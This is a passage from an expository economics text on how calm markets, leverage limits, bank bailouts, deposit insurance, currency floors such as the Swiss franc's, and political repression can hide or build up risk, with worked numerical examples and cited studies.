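The last row shows how a small loss can force a large sale. With leverage of 20, a 1% fall in prices reduces the bank's assets from 200 to 198 and its capital from 10 to 8. At the same leverage, the bank can hold only 160 of assets with capital of 8, so it has to sell 38.

The fall in prices may also raise measured volatility. If volatility returns to 2%, capital of 8 supports only 80 of assets, and the bank must sell 118, over half of what it owns. Samiri (2024) describes a similar effect on lending. When a bank with a Value-at-Risk limit expects more defaults, it can reduce its leverage, so credit falls by more than the loss of capital alone would cause. If many banks follow similar limits, their asset sales push prices down further, which forces more sales.

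The economists Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found evidence of this pattern in financial firms' accounts. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) showed that firms that continuously value their assets at market prices have higher leverage in booms and lower leverage in downturns. Securities dealers adjust their leverage mainly through repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. Changes in dealers' repos helped to forecast changes in the VIX, an index of the volatility that investors expect in the US stock market. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) found that leverage falls when Value-at-Risk rises. Adrian and Shin explain this with a model in which a firm keeps its probability of default constant, so it has to shed a great deal of debt in a downturn.

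A bank that behaves this way is about as likely to fail after markets calm as before, even if the calm lasts. In the example, its capital fluctuates by 20% both before volatility falls (10 times 2%) and afterwards (20 times 1%). If volatility returns to 2% before the bank has reduced its debt, the bank is in much greater danger.

In 2014 Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov published a model of a whole economy with a related result, which they called the volatility paradox. According to *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018), the paradox is that low volatility can increase the probability of a crisis throughout the financial system.

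### Two centuries of volatility and banking crises

Danielsson and his co-authors tested whether crises follow calm markets. They collected monthly share prices for 60 countries between 1800 and 2010. Only Britain and the United States have records for the whole period, and the average country's records cover 62 years. They adjusted the prices for inflation and measured each year's volatility by how widely the twelve monthly returns varied. They took the dates of 259 banking crises from a list by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff.

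A volatility of 15% may be calm for one country and turbulent for another, and what investors regard as normal changes over the decades. Danielsson and colleagues therefore compared each year with a slowly moving trend. If σₜ is the volatility in year t and τₜ is the trend, the trend is the line that minimizes

Σ(σₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum penalizes distance between the trend and the data, and the second penalizes changes in the trend's slope. A larger λ produces a smoother trend, and the researchers set it to 5,000. They calculated each year's trend using only data through that year, because people at the time could not have known what came next.

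They then separately averaged the deviations above and below the trend over the previous five years. Suppose the trend is steady at 15% and volatility over the five years is 12, 13, 16, 14 and 11%. The shortfalls are 3, 2, 0, 1 and 4 points, so low volatility averages 2 points. The only excess is 1 point in the third year, so high volatility averages 0.2 points.

In an analysis that controlled for inflation, public debt, national income and the quality of institutions, the level of volatility did not predict banking crises, but volatility below its trend did. For each point that volatility had averaged below trend, the chance of a crisis starting in a given year rose by about 1.01 percentage points, a large increase given that the average country's chance was about 2.9% a year.

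The effect depended on how long the calm had lasted. It was 0.64 points when the researchers looked back over one year, 1.01 over five years and 0.84 over ten. They suggest that people need several quiet years to change their expectations and build up debt, but that after a very long calm people see it as normal and stop adding risk.

High volatility had an estimated effect of 0.66 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero but also not significantly smaller than the effect of low volatility. The evidence that calm markets are dangerous is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more dangerous than turbulent ones. In emerging economies, unusually high volatility also predicted crises.

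Danielsson and colleagues also looked at whether debt grows after calm periods, which would help explain why crises follow them. In 37 countries since the 1960s, credit tended to rise above its trend after several years of low volatility. In a smaller set of countries since the 1980s, banks and other financial firms had higher leverage after such periods, even after accounting for the growth in credit. The leverage result is based on only 118 observations, compared with 875 for credit.

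### Where the relationship disappears

The relationship did not hold everywhere. Before 1914, neither high nor low volatility predicted banking crises. Danielsson and colleagues think this is because few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships rather than shareholder-owned companies. They also found no relationship in 24 richer countries between 1967 and 2006, whether they used Reinhart and Rogoff's crisis dates or a competing list by Christina and David Romer. They attribute this to the small number of crises in that sample, which would mean that forty years of data from two dozen countries are not enough to detect the effect.

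An earlier version of the study, *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2016), also covered stock market crashes and currency crises, in which a country's money suddenly loses value. Both high and low volatility made crashes more likely, but volatility had no effect on currency crises. Calm share prices are therefore a poor guide to whether a government can hold its exchange rate.

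The pattern is also irregular. In the 2018 version, the researchers grouped the crises into 48 episodes and found that volatility averaged about half a point below its trend in the five years beforehand. But it was above the trend before 21 of the 48. Volatility averaged slightly above its trend once six episodes with very large shortfalls are excluded: Argentina in 1989, 1995 and 2001, Mexico and Indonesia in 1994, and Peru in 1999. In Argentina and Peru, extreme inflation may have pushed the trend so high that volatility could be far below it and still be higher than in most countries.

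The main result does not depend on these six alone, because the estimated effect was larger in developed countries than in emerging ones. Before the 2007–2009 crisis, volatility in the affected countries averaged 0.8 points below its trend.

### Credit booms before crises

Evidence about debt itself is easier to interpret. In *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, Schularick and Taylor (2012) assembled records of bank lending in 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008. They tested whether inflation-adjusted loan growth over five years predicted a financial crisis in the following year. The ordinary chance of a crisis was just under 4%, and it rose by about 2.8 percentage points when loans had grown 7 percentage points a year faster than usual (one standard deviation).

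Credit predicted financial crises better than the amount of money in circulation, which economists had measured more often. Cash and similar narrow measures of money had no significant predictive power. Before the Second World War, loans and the broader money supply grew at almost the same rate, so either could be used to judge the state of the banks. Since the war, loans have grown about 2 percentage points a year faster, as banks have relied more on funding other than deposits.

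Given one year in which a crisis began and one in which none did, Schularick and Taylor's model assigned the higher risk to the crisis year 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When they predicted the years after 1983 using only earlier data, as a real forecaster would have to, the figure was 65%.

Danielsson and colleagues obtained 76% with low volatility in their own sample. In Schularick and Taylor's countries, they obtained 80% with low volatility and 85% after adding credit growth, although the two models differ in other ways. Much of their main model's fit came from separate adjustments for each region and decade, and a forecaster cannot know in advance how dangerous a decade will be. Without these adjustments, low volatility still predicted crises, but the measure of fit fell from 0.106 to 0.029.

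The estimated effect of low volatility on crises did not shrink when Danielsson and colleagues controlled for credit, as it should have if calm caused crises only by encouraging people to borrow. The total amount of credit may not reflect what matters most, such as a decline in the quality of loans. They cite earlier work by Greenwood and Hanson that found such a decline during credit booms. Calm may also lead to crises in some other way.

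### Objections to Minsky's account

Minsky's hypothesis can't be used to predict when a crisis will come, and statistical estimates help only a little. Suppose volatility has averaged 2 points below its trend for five years. Danielsson and colleagues estimate that this raises the yearly chance of a banking crisis from about 3% to 5%. If the risk stays at 5% for another five years, the chance of a crisis in that time is still only 23%, compared with 14% at the usual rate.

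In June 2014 Janet Yellen, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said low volatility concerned her to the extent that it might encourage risk-taking. No US banking crisis followed in the next five years. That doesn't refute the hypothesis, but someone who sold all their shares after hearing her would have missed a large rise in prices.

Calm and debt may also share a cause. A new financial technology or looser regulation could steady markets and encourage lending at the same time. Debt may even cause the calm, because easy credit lets weak companies refinance instead of failing, which keeps share prices steady. Measuring volatility before the crisis does not rule this out, because the credit boom that produced the calm could have begun even earlier. Danielsson and colleagues found that low volatility still predicted crises after they allowed for interest rates and general economic conditions,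 but they could not allow for every possible common cause.

The volatility records combine years when governments or central banks steadied prices with years when little disturbed them. They can support the idea that people take on more debt when losses are rare, but they cannot show that officials who prevent small losses cause larger ones. The statistics measure how often banking crises start, but not whether crises are deeper after a calm period or whether the losses outweigh what people gained from cheaper credit in the meantime.

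### Limiting debt during calm periods

The decades after the Second World War suggest that calm markets do not always lead to dangerous levels of debt. Between 1949 and 1972, under the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, many governments regulated banks tightly and restricted the movement of money across borders. Share prices were less volatile than between the wars, yet Danielsson and colleagues list only one banking crisis in those years, in Uruguay in 1971. They report in the World Economic Forum's *Does market volatility increase the risk of financial crises?* that the link between volatility and crises was much weaker in this period. Tight regulation is a plausible reason, but economic growth was also unusually fast in many countries, which made debts easier to repay.

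A simpler rule is a limit on leverage that stays the same when markets are calm. If the bank in the earlier example may never exceed leverage of 10, a fall in volatility from 2% to 1% does not allow it to borrow to buy more assets, and a 5% fall in prices takes half its capital instead of all of it. But the limit also stops the bank from lending more when the risk really has fallen. Because it treats all assets alike, it gives the bank a reason to choose riskier ones.

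A fixed limit does not prevent forced selling either. After a 1% fall in prices, the bank has assets of 99 and capital of 9, so its leverage is 11 and it must sell assets worth 9 to bring leverage back to 10. Regulators could avoid this by requiring extra capital in good years and letting banks use it in bad ones. In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed such a buffer. The buffer grows when credit is far above its trend, so regulators respond to the debt directly, without having to judge whether a calm market is safe.

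## Central bank backstops and bailouts

Banks take on more debt in calm years even when nobody has promised to save them. A backstop is a public promise, stated or expected, to lend to financial firms or rescue them in a crisis. It gives banks another reason to take on debt. But backstops also stop panics that would destroy sound banks, so any extra risk has to be weighed against the failures they prevent.

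### Lending in a panic

A bank lets depositors withdraw their money at any time but lends most of it out for years. Suppose a bank has 10 in cash and loans worth 90, and owes its depositors 90. It is solvent because it owns 10 more than it owes, and this difference is its capital. A rumour then leads depositors to withdraw 55. The bank hands over its cash and must raise another 45 by selling loans in a hurry. If buyers pay only three quarters of what the loans are worth, it has to sell 60 of them. It is left with loans worth 30 and still owes 35, so the panic has made it insolvent.

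A lender of last resort, usually the central bank, can prevent this by lending the bank 45. The bank then keeps all its loans and still has capital of 10. If the loans had been worth only 70 from the start, the same help would only have delayed the failure and let some depositors get their money out at the expense of others.

In his 1873 book *Lombard Street*, the British journalist Walter Bagehot described how a central bank should act in a panic. Economists usually summarize his rule as lending freely to solvent firms, against good collateral and at a high interest rate. The high rate discourages banks that can borrow elsewhere, and the collateral protects the central bank. Bagehot wanted the central bank to accept anything that counts as good security in ordinary times, since prices during a panic may be far too low. The rule is hard to apply because officials may have only a weekend to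 decide whether a bank is solvent, and its solvency can depend on whether they stop the panic.

Governments also insure deposits so that depositors have no reason to run. They sometimes give failing banks new capital, which is a bailout in the narrow sense. All three are blocking measures because they leave a bank's debts and bad loans in place.

### Moral hazard at one bank

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and deposits of 90, and can make either safe or risky loans. Ignoring interest on insured deposits, its owners face these outcomes:

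| | Safe loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the loans after a year | 103 | 120 or 80, equally likely |
| Average value | 103 | 100 |
| Owners' average share, deposits insured | 13 | 15 |
| Insurer's average loss | 0 | 5 |
| Owners' average share, deposits uninsured | 13 | 10 |

The risky loans are worse on average, but insurance makes them better for the owners, who receive 30 if the loans do well and lose only their 10 if the loans do badly. Without insurance, depositors who knew about the risky loans would demand to be owed 100 instead of 90, because they would recover only 80 in a bad year. The safe loans would then be better for the owners.

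Depositors can discipline a bank only if they can tell what it is doing, and most households can't. Deposit insurance therefore removes a check that was already weak when it came from small savers, though stronger when it came from large professional lenders.

The prospect of a bailout can tempt bank owners to take even more risk. *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011) is based on a model in which a bank that closes loses all its future profits, which gives it a reason to be careful. This reason weakens as a rescue becomes more likely.

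### Why banks take the same risks

A central bank that rescued every failing bank would encourage each bank to take more risk, whatever the others did. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, showed that a central bank that helps only in a general crisis can also do harm, because it encourages banks to take risks that could get them into trouble at the same time.

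"Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts" (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models banks that can grow faster by relying on short-term debt, but then lack the cash to keep their projects going in a crisis. The central bank can help them by lowering interest rates. Because lower rates affect the whole economy, they also finance projects that aren't worthwhile, and they encourage more short-term borrowing later. Much of this cost is the same however many banks need help, so the central bank acts only when many are in trouble.

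Suppose a rescue costs society a fixed 20 plus 1 for each bank saved, and each bank failure costs 3. The rescue is then worthwhile only if it saves more than ten banks. A cautious bank earns 4 every year. A bank with a lot of short-term debt earns 6 in an ordinary year. In a crisis, which has a 10% chance of happening each year, the indebted bank loses 30 without a rescue and breaks even with one.

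If the other banks are cautious, a bank that takes the risk earns an average of 2.4 a year, less than it would earn by being cautious too. If twenty others have already taken the risk, a rescue is certain and joining them earns 5.4. A bank that stays cautious then gives up profit for protection that the others get from the rescue.

Farhi and Tirole found that banks expecting a rescue would choose to take the same risks as other banks. Standard financial theory predicts the opposite, because an investment that pays off when others are losing money is especially valuable. As a result of the expected rescue, banks that might have failed one at a time fail together.

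Breaking up large banks would not help in this model, because many small banks with the same exposure would force the same rescue. A promise never to intervene would help if banks believed it, but the central bank does better by breaking that promise once a crisis arrives. Farhi and Tirole therefore recommend requiring banks to hold more liquid assets or limiting their short-term debt. If these rules are costly to enforce, they recommend applying them first to the banks that officials are most tempted to save.

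Their account fits some facts from before the 2007–2009 crisis. In January 2007, the short-term debt of investment vehicles set up by Citibank equalled 77% of the bank's capital. At ABN Amro the figure was 201%. But loopholes in capital rules made these vehicles attractive anyway, so the figures do not show that banks were counting on a rescue.

### German bank rescues

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used records of German banks from 1995 to 2006 to test whether banks with a better chance of rescue got into trouble more often. They estimated how likely each bank was to receive new capital if it got into trouble, based partly on regional politics. Simply comparing rescued banks with others cannot show whether rescues cause risk-taking, since only banks in trouble need rescuing.

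The method assumes that regional politics affects rescues but not how much risk banks take. For example, Dam and Koetter reported in an earlier working paper that rescues were less likely around state elections. In the published version, when the expected chance of rescue rose by two standard deviations, the yearly probability of distress rose from 6.6% to 9.4%, or 28 more troubled banks a year for every thousand.

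The assumption may not fully hold, because politicians often sat on the supervisory boards of German banks, and a state government that favoured rescues may also have favoured risky local lending. The rescue money came from the banking associations' own insurance funds, not from the government or the central bank. The result is still good evidence that expecting a rescue changes behaviour, but it concerns trouble at individual banks and is weak evidence about the size of financial crises.

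After Germany agreed in 2001 to end public guarantees for its savings banks, the banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, according to *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*. Investors demanded higher interest on the banks' bonds as soon as the decision became public. Neither change occurred at German banks that had never had the guarantee, so general economic conditions are unlikely to explain the changes.

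### Deposit insurance across countries

*Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) studied 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance made banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where coverage was generous, where institutions were weak and where banks could set their own interest rates. *Deposit Insurance and Bank Risk-Taking* (Lé, 2013) studied banks in 117 countries and found that they raised their leverage after their country adopted deposit insurance, which made them more likely to become insolvent.

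Governments may adopt deposit insurance because their banks already look shaky, which would produce a similar pattern. The finding is also disputed. *Banking instability and deposit insurance* covered 118 countries from 1980 to 2004 and found that insurance had no significant effect on insolvencies or runs by itself, only in combination with the amount of private credit.

These averages combine calm years with crises, when insurance should do the most good. Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2014) separated the two in *How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?*, using data on 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries. They counted a country as insured if it had explicit insurance in 2003 and had fully repaid depositors the last time a bank failed. They measured each bank's safety by how far its profits could fall, relative to their usual fluctuations, before its capital ran out.

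After adjusting for other differences, banks in countries with deposit insurance were about 38% less safe by this measure than banks in countries without it in 2004–2006, but about 25% safer in 2007–2009. Anginer and colleagues conclude that the insurance did more harm than good over the whole period. Their conclusion weights calm and crisis years equally, although a bank failure may do far more damage in a crisis.

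A second measure used the average daily losses on bank shares during the stock market's worst days to gauge how exposed banks were to a general collapse. Insurance made these losses 0.06 percentage points larger before the crisis and 0.57 points smaller during it. The harm exceeded the benefit only where insurance covered every deposit without limit. There, losses were 1.19 points larger before the crisis and 0.32 points smaller during it. These results are stronger evidence against unlimited insurance than against insurance in general.

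### When failures spread

About 9,000 US banks failed between 1930 and 1933, more than a third of the total. Some officials thought failures would clear out badly run firms and leave the economy healthier. Instead, frightened depositors withdrew cash from other banks, which stopped lending to pay them. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in 1963 that the Federal Reserve turned a recession into a depression by letting the money supply fall by about a third.

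In 2009, Gary Richardson and William Troost analysed a natural experiment in Mississippi, which a banking panic reached late in 1930. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which was responsible for the southern half of the state, lent freely to banks in trouble, while the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which was responsible for the northern half, did not.

| | Banks open in July 1930 | Banks open in July 1931 | Fall |
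|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta's half | 135 | 121 | 10% |
| St. Louis's half | 165 | 132 | 20% |

Both halves had the same state laws and similar farm economies. Wholesale trade also held up better in Atlanta's half, so the loans did more than keep useless banks open. This is strong evidence that a lender of last resort can save sound banks, though one episode cannot show how the expectation of help would affect banks over decades. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason found in 2003 that weak loans and poor local conditions, rather than panic, explained many of the period's bank failures.

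The US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September 2008. The next day, a money market fund that had lent Lehman $785 million announced that its shares were worth less than the dollar investors expected. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, which supplied much of the short-term credit that companies relied on. Within days the Treasury had to guarantee those funds, a much larger rescue than saving Lehman would have been.

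Critics of bailouts point instead to the rescue of Bear Stearns, another investment bank, which the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase take over in March 2008. Lehman's lenders may have expected similar help. Lenders who expect a rescue can ignore a falling share price, so Hett and Schmidt studied how closely the value of firms' debt followed that of their shares. They found that this link had already weakened after the Bear Stearns rescue, and that it almost disappeared after Lehman failed, when governments began supporting the rest of the system. The earlier rescue may therefore have made Lehman more dangerous, although a panic did follow when Lehman was allowed to fail.

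### The long quiet after 1934

Federal deposit insurance began in the United States in January 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. From the mid-1940s to the mid-1970s, fewer than ten banks failed in most years, and runs by ordinary depositors almost vanished. The country went four decades without a banking panic, which is a large benefit even if insurance later contributed to some failures.

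Insurance was one of several causes. Many of the weakest banks had already closed, and the government had put new capital into thousands of others. Congress had also limited the interest that banks could pay, which reduced competition and the temptation to take risks.

The quiet ended in the 1980s, when high interest rates left many savings and loan associations, which specialized in home loans, insolvent. Regulators let them stay open, and legislators gave them more freedom to invest. The owners had little left to lose and could still attract insured deposits, so many gambled on property, much like the bank in the payoff example. Over a thousand associations failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion. Deposit insurance prevented a run, but it also let insolvent lenders keep losing money for years.

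### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. The bonds lost value as rates rose in 2022, and by the end of the year the unrecorded losses were almost as large as the bank's capital. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold some bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed it on 10 March. About 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000 or otherwise uninsured.

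Two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the authorities guaranteed every deposit there and at Signature Bank, which had just failed in New York. They feared that without the guarantee, uninsured depositors would withdraw their money from many other regional banks, and that companies would be unable to pay their staff. Shareholders and some bondholders received no protection, and senior managers lost their jobs.

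The Federal Reserve also offered banks loans for up to a year against government-backed bonds, which it counted at face value. A bank could borrow $100 against a bond that would have sold for $85. These terms were more generous than Bagehot's rule, because the lower price reflected higher interest rates, not panic, and the Federal Reserve did not charge a high rate.

Erica Jiang and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the assets of US banks were worth about $2.2 trillion less than their accounts showed, so the weakness was not limited to one lender. Marco Cipriani, Thomas Eisenbach and Anna Kovner later used payment records to identify 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023. Large depositors drove the runs, and banks with weaker finances were more likely to suffer them. The banks that survived did so mainly by borrowing and raising deposit rates, which suggests that access to emergency credit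 mattered.

Large depositors therefore did little to discipline Silicon Valley Bank while it built up risk, and then they all withdrew their money at once. This research explains the run better than the guarantee's effect on later behaviour. Interest rates and supervision also changed after 2023, so it will be hard to tell whether the guarantee has led banks to take more risk.

When the First National Bank of Lindsay failed in Oklahoma in October 2024, uninsured depositors at first received only half of their money above the insurance limit. Officials did not expect that small failure to spread. Farhi and Tirole's argument would predict this contrast, which gives large depositors a reason to prefer banks whose failure officials would fear might spread.

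### Insurance with capital rules and orderly closure

Most rich countries now try to keep the protection against runs while making owners bear more of the losses, partly through capital requirements. In the payoff example, the owners prefer safe loans once their capital exceeds 14% of assets, even with full insurance. Capital is a draining measure because it reduces the bank's debt and leaves more to absorb losses.

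Early closure is meant to prevent a repeat of the savings and loan crisis. A 1991 US law requires regulators to restrict a bank as its capital falls, and normally to close it or take control of it soon after its capital drops to 2% of its assets. Regulators can sell the business or run it temporarily, so that customers keep access to their money even though the owners lose their investment. Large banks must also issue long-term debt that can absorb losses and undergo regular stress tests.

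The effect of deposit insurance on bank risk seems to depend a good deal on supervision. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2012) found that unlimited insurance did no significant harm before the crisis where supervisors had strong powers. Where their powers were weak, it increased the risk to the whole banking system even during the crisis. Dam and Koetter found that in Germany, measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissing them, reduced moral hazard, while warnings did not. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt question advising countries to adopt explicit insurance before they have dealt with weak supervision.

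The failure of Silicon Valley Bank exposed a gap in these arrangements. Accounting rules let the bank value most of its bonds at what it had paid for them, so its reported capital stayed well above the level at which regulators must step in. Supervisors knew about some of the problems but acted slowly. The 1991 law also includes an exception that allows officials to protect uninsured depositors if a failure threatens the whole system, and they used it in 2023.

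New Zealand introduced deposit insurance in July 2025, and Britain raised its insurance limit from £85,000 to £120,000 that December. A British law passed in 2025 also lets the Bank of England use money raised from the banking industry to recapitalize a failing small bank so that it can be sold. In September 2025, two US senators proposed insuring up to $10 million in business accounts that pay no interest. This would reduce the danger of another run like the one in 2023, but it would also give companies less reason to check whether their banks are sound.

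Switzerland and the United States have also moved in opposite directions on bank capital. The 2023 rescue of Credit Suisse left Switzerland with one very large bank, UBS, and in June 2025 the Swiss government proposed that UBS hold up to $26 billion more capital. In November 2025 US regulators loosened a leverage limit for the largest American banks, arguing that it discouraged them from holding and trading safe government bonds. The change makes room for more of that trading, but it also allows less capital at the banks that officials would be most tempted to rescue.

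## Fixed exchange rates and repressive governments

In *The Black Swan of Cairo* (2011), the former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth argued that policymakers who smooth out ups and downs in an economy or political system make it fragile while it looks safe. They wrote just after uprisings had toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, and they gave the same explanation for those events and the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility*, they compared such a system to a pile of sand that grows with no visible effect until it collapses. Blaming the last grain, they argued, is like blaming the Arab uprisings on rising commodity prices instead of on the dictatorships.

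They argue that suppression both hides risk and adds to it. A fixed exchange rate is a good place to test both claims, because trading leaves a detailed record of prices and the dates when the policy began and ended are well known.

### The Swiss franc floor

During the euro crisis of 2011, investors bought Swiss francs for safety. By August a euro cost little more than one franc, which made Swiss exports very expensive. On 6 September the Swiss National Bank set a minimum price of 1.20 francs per euro and promised to buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities" to defend it. The promise was believable because a central bank can always create more of its own money, whereas a central bank that tries to stop its currency from falling has to sell foreign reserves, which can run out.

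For three years a euro cost between 1.20 and about 1.26 francs. Meanwhile, the bank's holdings of foreign currency roughly doubled, to more than 500 billion francs, over three quarters of the country's yearly output. Those holdings would lose value as soon as the bank abandoned the floor, so the bank stood to lose more as they grew.

Some traders treated the floor as a limit on their losses. Suppose a trader buys 100,000 euros at 1.201 francs each, hoping for a small rise. While the floor of 1.20 francs holds, the most the trader can lose is 100 francs. According to Swissinfo, US rules let investors put down as little as 2% of the value of such a bet. The deposit here would be about 2,400 francs. If the euro falls to 1.05 francs, the trader loses 15,100 francs, more than six times the deposit, and owes the broker the difference.

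The Swiss National Bank abandoned its floor of 1.20 francs per euro without warning at 9.30 a.m. London time on 15 January 2015. *Gauging market dynamics using trade repository data* (Cielinska, Joseph and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs what followed. The euro fell through 1.20 francs after 47 seconds and reached 0.85 francs after 19 minutes. It then recovered to about 1.05, where it stayed for most of the day. The large banks that normally trade with everyone else mostly stopped doing so in the first 20 minutes, which helps to explain why the price overshot. The day's change was 23 times the typical daily movement of the previous eight years, but Cielinska and colleagues point out that the floor had made that typical movement artificially small.

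Clients of the US broker FXCM owed it about $225 million they did not have, and the British broker Alpari became insolvent. Institutional Investor's *Retail Currency Trading* gives losses of $107 million at the Danish firm Saxo Bank and a reported $150 million at Citigroup, which did not confirm the figure. The losses were serious for the firms and their clients but did not cause a wider financial crisis.

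Homeowners in Poland and elsewhere with mortgages in francs also lost money (Fortune, 2015). Most of the Polish loans dated from before 2009, however, so the floor could not have encouraged them. Two months before the franc jumped, Hungary had fixed the rate for converting its households' franc mortgages into forints. This reduced the risk that had built up and spared Hungarian borrowers the effects of the franc's rise.

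Mexico provides better evidence that a fixed rate encourages risky borrowing. Lorenza Martínez and Alejandro Werner found in 2002 that, while the peso was fixed, how much companies borrowed in dollars depended mainly on their size. After the peso began to float at the end of 1994, it depended mainly on whether they had export income to repay the debt.

### Whether anyone saw it coming

Some investors saw the risk despite the franc's stability. They bought options that would gain value if the euro fell below 1.20 francs, and the price of those options implied a probability that the floor would break. Jermann (2017), in *Financial Markets' Views about the Euro–Swiss Franc Floor*, calculated that in the first few months the floor usually had less than a 75% chance of surviving another three months. By August 2014 that chance was 95%, which still implies a nearly one in five chance of the floor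 breaking within a year if the risk stayed the same.

Hertrich and Zimmermann used a different model in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor* and found that the implied probability of a break rose to about 50% shortly before the floor ended. Investors pay extra for protection against disasters, so both sets of figures probably exaggerate the danger. Still, the option market gave some warning, and the traders with the largest debts did not act on it.

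Jordan (2015), the bank's chairman, explained in *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates* that the floor was no longer justified because the euro had fallen sharply against the dollar and had taken the franc down with it. In April, he added in *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* that defending the floor would have required rapidly growing purchases of foreign currency.

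The floor made the franc's worst day far worse, but whether it increased the total damage is less clear. Zurbrügg (2015), in *After the minimum exchange rate*, credits the floor with partly correcting a massive overvaluation, although he sat on the board that ran the policy. Without it, exporters would have faced a very expensive franc in 2011, during the euro crisis. Switzerland also avoided a recession in 2015.

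### A floor that ended quietly

The Czech National Bank set a similar floor in November 2013, at about 27 koruna per euro, and ended it in April 2017. The koruna rose less than 2% that day and about 6% by the end of the year. The Czech bank had also accumulated foreign currency worth more than half the country's yearly output, so a large stock of reserves does not by itself lead to a crash.

The main difference between the two exits was how much notice investors had. The Czech central bank had told them for months that it would keep the floor until at least the second quarter of 2017. Many bought koruna in advance, expecting it to rise. When the bank removed the floor, they already held what they wanted and some were trying to sell, which kept the price down. In Switzerland, many traders had bet against the franc and had to buy it immediately.

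Giving notice was expensive because the Czech bank had to sell koruna to investors at the old price, and it bought tens of billions of euros in the last few months of the policy. The Swiss bank faced greater demand for its currency and was already worried about the size of its purchases, so it might not have been able to afford the same approach.

### How repression hides opposition

A repressive government can look secure until just before it falls. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explained that people who dislike their government hide their dislike as long as the opposition seems weak, which he called preference falsification. In his model, each person has a threshold, the percentage of the population that must already be protesting before that person will join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had used thresholds in a similar way in 1978 to explain riots.

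Consider two societies of ten people that differ only in the second person's threshold.

| | Thresholds (% already protesting) | People who protest |
|---|---|---|
| First society | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| Second society | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |

In the first society, the person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because one person is 10% of the population and nobody else will join until 20% are protesting. In the second society, the second person joins once 10% are protesting. That brings the total to 20%, so the third person joins, then the fourth, and so on until only the last person stays at home.

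Suppose the second society starts out like the first, and then a minor event lowers one person's threshold from 20 to 10. Until then, the ruler sees one protester and nine citizens who seem loyal. Asking the citizens would not help, because people who fear punishment lie to pollsters and informers, and they may not know their own thresholds until a crowd passes their door. The ruler would learn little even from an accurate measure of average discontent, since the average threshold falls only from 47 to 46.

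In *Now out of never* (1991), Kuran applied the model to the fall of the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989. Once it seemed that Soviet troops would not intervene, protest became less dangerous, and each success encouraged people in the next country. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October and the police did not fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Of East Germans polled the following year, 76% said that the peaceful revolution had taken them completely by surprise. Kuran also warned that people who join late tend to claim that they were always opponents, so memories collected afterwards exaggerate how visible the opposition had been.

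The model supports the claim that repression hides the risk of revolt, but not that it adds to the risk, because opposition does not have to grow while it is hidden. Harsher punishment also raises thresholds, so repression can make a government safer from revolt as well as making it look safer. If punishment raised every threshold in the second society by 10 points, even the first person would stay at home.

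Rulers can also block protest and still see discontent. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead people to gather in the streets.

### Five signs of a fragile state

In *The Calm Before the Storm* (2015), Taleb and Gregory Treverton, a scholar of intelligence, tried to identify fragile countries without predicting what would bring them down. They listed five signs: centralized government, an economy that depends on few sources of income, heavy debt, little political change, and no record of surviving a major shock in roughly the past two decades. They thought two signs together were more than twice as dangerous as one.

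Taleb and Treverton's main example compared Syria with Lebanon. Syria looked stable in early 2011 under a family that had ruled for four decades, while Lebanon had been through a long civil war and the assassination of a former prime minister. By 2013 the Syrian war had killed over 100,000 people, and Lebanon had not collapsed. They also rated Saudi Arabia as very fragile and found no signs of fragility in Italy, despite its 14 prime ministerial terms in 25 years.

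Critics replied that the five signs would not have singled out Syria beforehand. No sector made up more than about a quarter of Syria's economy, its foreign debt was low, and the government had survived an uprising in 1982 and a change of leader in 2000. Lebanon's debt, by contrast, was growing. The critics also asked how former Soviet states could count as relatively stable when Ukraine's government had fallen in 2014 and a war had followed.

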